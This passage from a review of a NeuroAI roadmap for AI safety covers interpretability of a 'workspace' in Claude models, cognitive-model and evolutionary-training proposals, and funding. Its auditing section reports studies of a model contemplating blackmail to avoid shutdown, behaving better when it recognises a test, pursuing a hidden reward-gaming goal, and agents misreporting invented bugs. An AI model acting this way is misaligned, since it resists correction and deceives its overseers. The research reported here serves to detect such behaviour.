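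The researchers could also swap two concepts. Each token has its own direction in the model's activity, so they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions was present, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. They used the term "J-space" for the content that a few such directions can describe, and ran a test for each property of a workspace.

| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
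|---|---|---|
| People can report its contents | Swap the sport the model has silently chosen | The model names the new sport |
| People can hold a thought on purpose | Ask for 3² − 2 while the model copies an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the lens |
| Reasoning depends on it | Swap "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the web-spinning animal has | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
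| Many processes can read it | Swap "France" for "China" in several different questions | Capital, language and continent all change |
| Automatic skills bypass it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" as the model reads Spanish | The model says the text is French but continues it in Spanish |
| Its capacity is small | Show a long list of unrelated words | About six are present at a time, one or two in any layer |

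The swaps are stronger evidence than removing transistors, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer. Damage might stop the model from counting a spider's legs, but it would be unlikely to make the model give the number for an ant. In 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. The same swap was less reliable across many kinds of question, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled.

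Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the model's activity. They used another method to find the model's representation of an intermediate concept, then split it into a J-space part, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the model's answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

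The experiment closest to the contrast between conscious and automatic processing used the model's count of the characters in a line, which it needs to break lines at the right place. The count was absent from the J-space during ordinary writing but appeared there when the researchers asked for a line's length. Changing the count there from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not alter where it broke its lines.

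Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token had a similarly selective effect. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers suppressed them across enough layers, it failed almost every question that needed a hidden intermediate step. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

### How far the comparison with the brain holds

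The evidence for ignition is weaker. Dehaene and Naccache noted that an early version of the study had not demonstrated it, and Gurnee and colleagues later tested for it by blending the input for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. The jump was only slightly sharper in the J-space than in the model's activity as a whole, so it may be a general property of the middle layers rather than a sign of entry into a workspace.

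Dehaene and Naccache also point to structural differences. In the brain, loops of connections sustain the workspace, which Dehaene and Naccache expect to depend on specialised neurons with long fibres. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, and the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They still call the study a landmark, but it supports a theory they helped create, and Anthropic invited them to comment on it.

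Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a more basic objection in the external commentary. They point out that a workspace is supposed to connect specialised modules, and that Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has any. Without modules, it is less clear what broadcasting to the whole system means. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and argues that the study drops most of the theory's requirements and keeps those that naturally come with the ability to report something.

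Hoel's criticism is fair for ignition and modules, but less fair for the line-length experiment. The model used the same information in both conditions, but the information entered the J-space only when the task required a report or further reasoning. A tool designed to find reportable information would not necessarily have found this difference.

Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory, and he thinks this discovery matters more than the analogy. He expected one from first principles, because a model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and a shared format is efficient if many later steps might need it. That reasoning weakens the claim that neuroscience was necessary. Neuroscience did contribute the choice of experiments, especially those that compare flexible and automatic uses of the same information.

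Nanda and two colleagues also tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. They confirmed the core claims, though some effects were weaker, and reproduced the tests involving several languages and misspelled words. They could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic tests, possibly because of their own errors or because Qwen is less capable. For questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, since a model may represent "France" and "Paris" so similarly that it hardly needs a separate step to get from one to the other.

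### Using the lens to audit a model

For safety, the lens is most useful if it reveals thoughts that a model doesn't express. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job in which it read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed about 30 directions for words like "fake" and "test", it attempted blackmail in 13 trials, and the rate at which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

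This suggests that recognising a test contributed to the model's good behaviour, which would make its results in such tests less reassuring. Nanda offers a more mundane explanation. Suppressing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes while reasoning affects what it does next.

The lens also revealed a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model catered to supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, without telling users. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never showed them for a normal model. An older and simpler lens, which applies the model's output weights directly to its middle layers, showed neither word. Nanda was impressed, but warned that training a narrow goal into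 a model may keep that goal active all the time. Goals that arise by accident could be harder to detect.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, and their results imply that a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. The lens also shows only concepts that a single token can express, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. Nanda expects many false alarms and would use the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations.

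Beyond monitoring, the researchers tested whether teaching a model what to say when asked to reflect would change how it thinks when nobody asks. They expected it would if a model thinks with concepts it is ready to say. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. Then, without asking it to reflect, they tested it on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Suppressing the ethical concepts that training had added to the J-space raised the score to 0.22.

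This is good evidence that the added concepts caused the improvement. But Nanda points out that various theories of how language models work could have inspired the same training, so its success is only weak evidence that the comparison with the brain is right.

### Using AI interpretability on brains

Mineault and colleagues think that applying methods from AI to neuroscience is underexplored and likely to be valuable. Dehaene and Naccache say neuroscientists can still only dream of swapping one conscious thought for another and watching the effect on reasoning. Researchers can make comparable swaps in a digital twin, and Bertram and colleagues already treated a model of the brain as something to interpret in their study of the mouse twin.

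A twin can also supply the derivatives needed for the Jacobian lens. Researchers could calculate how a small change in one group of simulated neurons would affect all the others, averaged over thousands of films. Activity patterns with unusually wide effects would be candidates for signals that the brain broadcasts. Researchers would have to produce those patterns in a living animal to check the prediction.

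AI research has also given neuroscientists the question of whether the brain, like a language model, packs many concepts into the same units as overlapping directions. Dehaene and Naccache originally predicted that conscious contents would depend partly on dedicated cells, but some recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex offer tentative evidence of overlapping directions. If larger recordings confirm this, sparse autoencoders would be a natural way to separate the concepts, though they need a great deal of data, which is still scarce for brains.

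## Cognitive models and evolutionary training

Two of the roadmap's proposals don't depend on recordings of neurons. One would describe human thinking as computer programs and build AI systems that reason in a similar way. The other would train AI systems through the stages of animal evolution. The hope is that a system organised like a human mind, or with a similar history, will behave more predictably in untested situations.

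### Thinking as a probabilistic program

Cognitive architectures are formal theories of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs and decides what to do. Researchers have mostly built them by hand for narrow tasks. Mineault and colleagues want to scale them up with probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices with stated probabilities. These programs can simulate behaviour, or be run in reverse to infer the causes of observed behaviour.

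Suppose a program describes a colleague leaving the office. She expects rain with probability 0.3. If she expects it, she takes an umbrella with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. An observer who sees her take one can work backwards:

$$P(\text{expects rain} \mid \text{umbrella}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.79$$

The program is a small model of another person's mind, and an engineer can read every assumption in it. If a robot using it kept misjudging people, the engineer could check whether the 0.3 or the 0.9 was wrong. In a language model, the same assumptions would be spread across a huge number of weights.

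Cognitive architectures have separate modules for abilities such as perception, memory and planning, with defined connections between them. The main safety argument for these architectures is that engineers could test each module on its own, monitor what passes between modules, and stop a dangerous plan before it reached the module that carries out actions.

Modules that pass their own tests can still fail together, for example if a planner treats an old memory as current. Mineault and colleagues also want the programs to call large language models as components, because hand-written rules can't cover everyday life. An inspector could see such a component's inputs and outputs but not why it produced those outputs, so the surrounding program would reveal less as the language model did more of the thinking.

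The time needed to work backwards also grows rapidly with the number of unknowns. Thirty unknowns that can each be true or false have $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. People can't check them all, so Mineault and colleagues assume that minds are "resource-rational", meaning they make the best use of limited computing power. A model of human thought therefore has to include people's shortcuts as well as their beliefs.

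### The three proposed models

People learn quickly partly because they start with useful assumptions, such as that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Researchers call these inductive biases, and have found them very hard to write down outside small demonstrations. Mineault and colleagues would instead record many people performing well-chosen tasks and let AI systems learn the biases from the data. They propose three foundation models:

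- A behavioural model would predict what people or animals do in a wide range of tasks. Researchers could test ideas on it without running a new experiment each time.
- A cognitive model would take a task and the behaviour it produced, and write the source code of a probabilistic program that explains the behaviour.
- An inference model would run such programs quickly, making human-like trade-offs between accuracy and effort. Its training data could include how long people take to answer.

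Together, the three would turn a description of a task into a readable account of how a person would think about it. Engineers could then delete a prejudice from the program, which is hard to do with a network that has absorbed one. Mineault and colleagues hope that AI systems built this way would be suitably cautious in new situations and keep stable goals when circumstances change.

The plan also needs a programming language that would take about as much work to develop as PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks. Mineault and colleagues find it reassuring that the plan's technical risks are mostly independent. But if the data, training and language were all essential and each had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would have only about a 50% chance.

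### Centaur, a model of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version of the behavioural model. Called Centaur, it is a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Marcelo Mattar co-wrote both this paper and the roadmap's chapter on cognitive architectures.

The team converted 160 experiments into text to build a dataset called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They left the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and trained only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

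Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. The table shows these scores as typical probabilities, calculated as $e^{-\text{score}}$. Psychologists designed the specialist models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
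| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The three-option task was new to it, but its training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model that could do all these types of task in a human-like way.

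Critics dispute how Centaur achieves its accuracy. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed the instructions should then have stopped matching people, but Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks. Its accuracy fell, so it makes some use of the instructions, but Liu and Ding think it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

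Predicting a person's next choice is also much easier than behaving like a person. If someone changes their choice once in 100 trials, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that used this rule to generate choices would never switch.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur by having it make its own choices. In a gambling task where the better option switched halfway through, Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted more normally. This comparison was with a simulated learner, not people. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning.

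The two teams disagree about the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not get better at choosing the better option from trial to trial as people do. Both results can be right, since different ways of learning can produce similar total scores. The trial-by-trial comparison is more informative for a safety researcher who wants to know how a simulated person would respond to a surprise.

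In their own tests, Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Other critics object in principle. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because the model proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show whether a system thinks.

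These objections count against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for the roadmap's plan, which relies on the cognitive model for explanation. Centaur is still useful to that plan if it helps researchers find readable theories that are true of people.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. Some of them had worked on Centaur, and Younes Strittmatter had also co-written the critique with Namazova. In their task, people choose between two products using up to five ratings of differing reliability. AI agents proposed theories as short programs, designed experiments to tell them apart, collected answers from Centaur instead of people, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. They repeated this cycle 25 times.

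The best resulting theory is easy to read. In it, a person checks the ratings from most to least reliable and stops if one difference stands out. If none does, they add up all the differences, giving reliable ratings more weight. On ten experiments with real people, the theory's predictions of how often people chose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 for the two textbook theories that the agents started from. Theories that the same system had found using those ten experiments did only slightly better, at about 13.

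Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator only needs to be accurate where theories disagree to help choose between them. But the starting theories were easy to improve on, because both ignore how large the differences between ratings are. The task was also close to Centaur's training data, and the researchers recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from that data. Nobody has yet used this method to produce a theory of honesty or caution, which would be much more useful for safety than a theory of shopping choices.

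### The ARC puzzles and the human advantage

Mineault and colleagues recommend choosing which human abilities to study by looking for tasks on which people greatly outperform AI. Their main example is ARC, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. When they wrote, language models had not reached human level on ARC even with enormous amounts of computing. Mineault and colleagues took such gaps as a sign that people had useful inductive biases that AI lacked.

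General-purpose frontier models have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, without their developers first working out which assumptions people bring to the puzzles. Performance gaps like this one are therefore a poor guide to what AI needs from cognitive science, since ordinary development may close them before researchers have collected the human data. The suite of ARC-like puzzles that the roadmap recommends would need constant replacement.

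A high score doesn't show that a model solves the puzzles as people do or would fail in the same places. The case for readable modules also never depended on people being better at puzzles. If anything, it becomes stronger as models grow more capable without becoming easier to inspect. High scores most weaken the argument that human-like biases are necessary for flexible reasoning, which also weakens a commercial reason for AI companies to adopt those biases.

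### Training in evolutionary order

Zador wrote the roadmap's chapter on an evolutionary curriculum. He is concerned about "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. For example, an image-recognition network labelled a cow on sand as a camel because it relied too much on the background. Zador argues that animals avoid this error because their vision evolved to pick out predators, prey and mates from their surroundings. Engineers can correct individual alien errors, but they can't list them all in advance.

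Zador proposes training agents in virtual worlds on tasks that follow the order of evolution. The agents would first learn to move around and head for goals, then to combine several senses, to chase and escape, to cooperate, and finally to use tools. He would copy only this order from evolution. The agents would learn by gradient descent, which is much faster than random mutation, and pass on what they had learned to the next generation.

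Modern humans appeared less than a million years ago, after some 500 million years of animal evolution, so abstract reasoning took less than 0.2% of that time to evolve. Zador infers that abstract reasoning is easy to develop once the foundations are in place. But language models can already do advanced mathematics without having learned to control a body, so those foundations are not a precondition for reasoning, and an evolutionary training curriculum has to be justified by safer behaviour.

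Zador illustrates the benefit with a search problem. Suppose that reaching a good solution takes 20 choices between left and right, and that only one sequence is correct. Checking every path means trying up to $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Four known waypoints divide the route into five stretches of four choices, and the searcher can finish each stretch before starting the next:

$$5 \times 2^4 = 80$$

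With $k$ equal stretches, the search falls from $2^N$ paths to $k \cdot 2^{N/k}$.

The saving assumes that the waypoints are known and lie on the way to the solution. If the third waypoint is on the wrong branch, the searcher reaches it and never finds the target. If each of the four waypoints had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right would be only 41%. Evolution's waypoints led to humans, but the path passed through bodies, environments and accidents that a simulation would leave out.

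Passing a waypoint is also weaker evidence of progress for a neural network than in the example, because very different networks can learn to walk equally well, and only some may be on the way to a human-like mind. Gradient descent gives engineers some guidance at every step, so they don't search blindly. With perfect guidance, the example would take only 20 choices. Zador acknowledges that his example greatly simplifies the problem, and he uses it mainly to argue that waypoints could steer training towards the solutions animals found.

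### The genomic bottleneck

Zador's other component is a limit on what each generation can inherit. Specifying every connection in a human brain could take $10^{15}$ bits, but the genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. The genome is about 170,000 times too small to do this (Zador puts the gap at a million times or more), so it has to contain rules for growing the connections instead of a list of them.

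Researchers have copied this with a small "genomic" network that generates the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a short label, and the small network $g$ calculates the strength of a connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins:

$$w_{ij} = g_\theta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the labels and $\theta$ is the small network's own weights. Connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others takes a million weights, which a genomic network with 10,000 weights would compress a hundredfold. Training adjusts $\theta$, and only $\theta$ passes to the next generation.

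In experiments, large networks generated this way can perform well before any learning of their own, much as a newborn animal has innate abilities. In a later version, the genome stores the probabilities of connections between cell types, so each network it generates is slightly different. This version did better at high compression, and its population of networks together outperformed the single network produced by the earlier method.

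Zador expects the bottleneck to filter out alien errors because it leaves no room for quirks. That would work for errors that are complicated to describe, but a compressed genome may keep a very short rule like "sand means camel" if it predicts the labels well, and discard the more complicated rule about the animal's shape. Zador recognises that an error which survives compression probably reflects something about the task or the environment. Avoiding such errors therefore depends less on compression than he hopes, and more on the choice of tasks.

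### AI domestication

Zador uses dogs as the model for the social stages of the curriculum. Dogs became good at reading people because, as social mammals, they already shared many of the brain circuits people use for emotion and social contact. He thinks AI agents raised through similar stages would share enough basic behaviour with people to be easy to align, and calls this "AI domestication". He also expects them to learn to balance competing goals, as a thirsty zebra does when it decides whether to drink from a river full of crocodiles.

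Zebras are also social mammals, but attempts to domesticate them have failed. Wolves had the same circuits as the first dogs and remained dangerous. Dogs became tame because people bred the friendlier animals over many generations, so selection mattered as well as shared ancestry. An AI curriculum would need a similar test of friendliness at each generation, and a capable agent might learn to pass it without being friendly. People also controlled the dogs' food and breeding throughout, and they may not have similar control over a more capable AI system.

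The proposed curriculum includes predators, prey and competition, so agents would practise hunting and outwitting others before they learned to cooperate. Without those stages, the curriculum would no longer follow the evolutionary order that is supposed to make the method work.

No experiment has yet tested whether this kind of training makes an agent safer. Zador proposes checking whether agents recognise animals against unusual backgrounds and whether they weigh risk against reward as animals do. A useful control would be to train a second group of agents on the same tasks in a shuffled order. If both groups made equally few alien errors, the variety of tasks would explain the benefit, and developers could ignore evolutionary history.

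## Who funds this work and how much

Most of the money behind the roadmap's proposals comes from funders who want to understand the brain or treat its diseases. Only a few funders cite AI safety, and they spend much less. Funders' goals affect what researchers record. For example, a laboratory studying Alzheimer's disease might buy the same microscope as one working on AI safety, but it is unlikely to show its animals adversarial images.

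### The Amaranth Foundation and the Enigma Project

James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, founded the Amaranth Foundation, which published the 2024 roadmap. The foundation says in *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience* that it has donated or committed more than $50 million over the past few years. That total covers NeuroAI, new neurotechnology, brain ageing and the genetics of people who live to 100, with no breakdown by field.

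Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024), a summary of a press article, gives a larger figure of $200 million for Fickel's commitment to brain and longevity research. This may include investments as well as grants, since one of the ventures is a company, Bexorg, and Amaranth has a sister organisation, Starbloom Capital, that invests in longevity and NeuroAI.

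AI safety is one of Amaranth's purposes. *Patrick Mineault*, in The Transmitter, describes Mineault's job at Amaranth as making AI safer through insights from neuroscience. But Amaranth gives five initiatives as examples of Fickel's support, of which two concern ageing and three (E11 Bio, Forest Neurotech and the Enigma Project at Stanford) build tools or models for neuroscience.

Enigma is building a foundation model of the brain. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks of about a billion weights, trained on simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. The team's share of a Stanford computing cluster has grown from 8 to 64 graphics processors. Mineault and colleagues think neuroscience needs computing on the scale of the leading AI models to affect AI safety. Companies train those models on tens of thousands of processors.

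Stanford's account doesn't include a budget. It lists possible applications to neurological disorders, brain-computer interfaces and AI that learns more like a brain, but not to AI safety. Tolias, a co-author of the roadmap and co-founding director of Enigma, wants to design AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable", according to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*. Interpretability would help with assurance, though smarter AI could make the problem harder.

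Live Forever Club lists digital brain modelling "for safer AI" among the projects Fickel supports, which probably refers to Enigma. If so, the funder and the laboratory give different reasons for the same work. The work could serve both purposes, but the laboratory chooses the experiments.

Expertise from the project is also moving into AI development. Metamorphic, which is building AI from large-scale recordings of neurons, tells job applicants that its founders worked on MICrONS, Neuropixels and Enigma. It hopes to learn what makes the brain efficient, flexible and robust. A funder who pays for a brain model to make AI safer can't easily stop others from using the same methods to make AI more capable.

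### The Foresight workshop

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit founded in 1986, supports technology that is too early or too interdisciplinary for established institutions. Of the funders in this section, it ties neurotechnology most directly to AI safety. In May 2024 it held a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California, on whether brain-computer interfaces or whole-brain emulation could arrive soon enough to make advanced AI safer. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that more than sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders took part. Two companies, AE Studio and Protocol Labs, helped pay for junior researchers to attend.

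Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and Payne all attended, six months before the roadmap appeared. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a major AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, also attended, but that doesn't show that Open Philanthropy paid for any of this work.

The participants voted on approaches, split into groups and estimated what each approach would cost:

| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
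|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain from its wiring and activity | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
| Mouse model learned from recordings and behaviour | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Macaque model of the same kind | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Human model of the same kind | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces that enhance human abilities | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
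| Editing the genes of embryos to raise intelligence | $10–100 million | Under 5 years to a birth |
| AI agents with social instincts | $1 million | 3 years |

Rao calls these ballpark figures and notes that the participants did not all agree. Some of the figures also conflict. The group working on models learned from recordings estimated $5–10 million for mouse studies and 20 years for a comprehensive human model, while the table lists $20 million and 7 years. Schons later estimated that a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, which he considers optimistic.

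The embryo figure shows how broadly the workshop interpreted neurotechnology for safe AI. The idea is that smarter people would have a better chance of making AI safe. But a child born within five years would need about two more decades to become a researcher, and the group acknowledged that enhanced people could also build unsafe AI faster.

The cheapest proposal, for AI agents with social instincts, comes closest to ordinary AI research. The group wanted to combine attention schema theory with agents that must keep a vulnerable simulated body in balance. According to this theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same mechanism to understand what others are attending to. The group hoped to produce agents with a strong aversion to harming people, and proposed a benchmark to test for that aversion. It acknowledged that an AI system could misuse its understanding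 of other people's feelings. Two of the group's eight members worked for AE Studio, one of the workshop's sponsors.

### Foresight's grants

Foresight began its AI safety grants in 2023 and spends part of the money on neurotechnology. Three recipients presented their work at the workshop. Catalin Mitelut builds artificial agents from recordings of rodent behaviour and studies their rewards and their vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Logan Collins is developing a way to image expanded brain tissue with X-rays, and Roman Bauer simulates how a brain grows from a single cell.

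Foresight Institute's call for neurotechnology describes another project, which would measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs. This would supply some of the information missing from the worm's wiring map. The project's connection to AI safety is indirect, since it depends on a better understanding of neurons leading to more predictable AI.

The sums are small. Foresight Institute gives about $5 million a year across four areas, including neurotechnology. An equal split would give neurotechnology about $1.25 million a year, though Foresight doesn't state how it divides the money. The 2026 programme has about $3 million a year for a wider range of subjects, including longevity and nanotechnology, and most grants are between $10,000 and $100,000, according to fundsforNGOs. A $100,000 grant would cover a tenth of the cost of the workshop's cheapest proposal.

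Grants of this size suit experiments on robustness or interpretability better than brain mapping. Collins can use one to test his method on small tissue samples, but the workshop participants estimated that a dedicated X-ray facility for mapping brains would cost $10–20 million.

At the time of the workshop, Foresight was also planning a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for whole-brain emulation. The workshop estimated that this would pay for one mouse model. Foresight separately announced a $1 million prize for a mouse emulation based on recordings and behaviour. Foresight would pay the prize only after a team succeeded, so a team would first have to raise $20 million elsewhere for a chance to win it.

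In its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, Foresight Institute invites proposals for brain-aligned AI models and biologically inspired interpretability tools, but tells applicants that the programme's focus is changing and that it will fund only a few exceptional projects in the next round. In *Grants*, it lists neuroscience, biology and nanotechnology under a call for "AI-first science". This appears to reverse the original aim, from using neuroscience to make AI safer to using AI to speed up neuroscience.

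### Focused research organisations

Amaranth also funds E11 Bio, which Convergent Research set up as a focused research organisation. Mineault and colleagues recommend coordinated organisations like it for building tools and collecting data, and ordinary academic grants for work that mainly produces knowledge.

A focused research organisation can employ a full team for as long as a tool takes to build, then close. To develop its barcoding method, PRISM, E11 Bio needed people who could engineer viruses, expand tissue, run microscopes and write tracing software, all working on one method for years. A university laboratory depends on doctoral students, who need papers of their own and then leave. A start-up can keep its specialists, but it needs revenue from customers, which a free brain map doesn't bring in.

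Theoretical questions need a different funding arrangement. Nobody knows why matching brain activity makes networks more robust, so a funder couldn't set milestones for one large team to find out. Supporting several small groups with different explanations would be cheaper, because a wrong guess would cost only one grant.

Focused research organisations commit to a technique early, which makes it harder for them to change direction than for a funder with ten small grants. E11 Bio chose barcodes to reduce human proofreading, but Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut proofreading sharply without them. E11 Bio can still combine both methods.

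E11 Bio gives AI safety as a reason for its work. Rao reports that at the Foresight workshop, Payne named three ways brain wiring maps could help. Researchers could study the circuits behind social instincts, use wiring data to limit the number of unknowns in a brain emulation, and build interfaces that keep people involved in controlling AI. He thought these uses could produce results within a decade.

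### Money for neuroscience in general

The largest commitments are mainly for purposes other than AI safety. The Astera Institute, founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. Press reports put McCaleb's pledges at $600 million for neuroscience and another $1 billion for brain-inspired AI. He thinks AI researchers focus too much on transformers and would benefit from studying the human brain more closely.

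That argument is about capability, but Byrnes also works at Astera, where he studies how to give AI systems human-like social motives. His work depends more on reading and thinking than on equipment, so even a small share of Astera's money could matter. One per cent of Astera's $1 billion over ten years would be $1 million a year, not far below what neurotechnology would get if Foresight split its $5 million equally.

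The Allen Institute, where the roadmap co-author Anton Arkhipov works, has begun a $400 million programme to develop genetic medicines for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. According to Neurotech Reports' *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*, $200 million comes from the Allen Institute through the Fund for Science and Technology, $100 million from the Bezos family, and a combined $100 million from Amazon's cloud-computing business, the National Institutes of Health and the charity EverythingALS. Better viruses for delivering genes to neurons might also help with barcoding, but the programme is not designed to record behaviour or build models of healthy brains. The institute's plan to map circuits of the mouse basal ganglia is much more relevant to AI safety.

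Public money has also supported relevant work whose main purpose was not AI safety. The US BRAIN Initiative helped pay for the technology that now records thousands of neurons at once, and the National Science Foundation's NeuroAI workshop dealt mainly with making AI more capable and efficient. Wellcome, which estimated the cost of the mouse wiring map, is a health research charity. Marblestone and Payne want Congress to fund a $150 million programme specifically for AI safety, about three times what Amaranth has reported giving.

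Mineault and colleagues expect general tools and data to help AI safety as well as neuroscience. But a dataset helps with safety only if it includes the right conditions, such as adversarial images, and recordings of responses to those images are still scarce.

Safety funders could fill such gaps by paying for part of a larger project, if its leaders agreed. One per cent of the imaging planned for the Stanford Digital Brain Project, for example, would be 140 hours, more than enough to show volunteers adversarial images or have them play cooperative games.

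### Comparison with other safety funding

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at more than $10 million, for research on the safe development and use of leading AI models and for independent tests of what they can do. That is about as much as Foresight grants across all its subjects in two to three years.

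These funders don't provide the figures needed to compare the two fields as a whole. The AI Safety Fund is only one source of money for technical safety research, and AI companies also pay for their own safety teams. The neuroscience total depends on what counts as safety funding. All of Amaranth's $50 million would be five times the size of the AI Safety Fund, but the total might be very small if it included only experiments that test whether brain data makes AI safer.

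The narrower definition is more useful for judging whether the field has had a fair test. Wang and colleagues' mouse twin, for example, required expensive recordings, but their study didn't test whether the twin could make an AI system safer. Spending more on such models would not answer that question unless someone also funded that test.

### Interests of the roadmap's authors

Many of the roadmap's authors work at organisations that could receive money if funders followed its advice.

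| Organisation | Roadmap authors | Connection to the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Amaranth Foundation | Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng | Published the roadmap; funds Enigma and E11 Bio |
| Basis | Bingham, Mackevicius, Schroeder, Tavares | Builds software for probabilistic reasoning |
| Stanford University | Tolias, Sanborn | Home of the Enigma Project |
| E11 Bio | Payne | Maps brain wiring |
| Convergent Research | Marblestone | Sets up focused research organisations |
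| Allen Institute | Arkhipov | Records, maps and simulates mouse brains |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Zador | He proposed the evolutionary curriculum |
| Yale and New York University | Jara-Ettinger, Mattar | Both study human thinking |

Some of the connections involve Amaranth. Peng co-wrote the roadmap and led Amaranth's funding of Enigma and E11 Bio. Marblestone runs Convergent Research and sits on Amaranth's advisory board. Jarod Rutledge, a reviewer thanked in the roadmap, leads Amaranth's longevity work.

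These interests don't seem to have determined every conclusion. Basis has more authors on the roadmap than any other organisation, yet neither set of closing recommendations includes better cognitive architectures. Tolias helped run two of the early experiments on training networks with brain data, but the roadmap's assessment of that method is still pessimistic.

Conflicts of interest matter most for estimates that outsiders can't easily check. For example, the head of the organisation that would make the barcoded mouse map co-wrote the roadmap that puts its cost at $7 million. A funder could reduce the risk of relying on this estimate by first paying for a sample ten times larger than the pilot, then using the actual cost to decide whether to pay for the rest.

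## How AI safety researchers have responded

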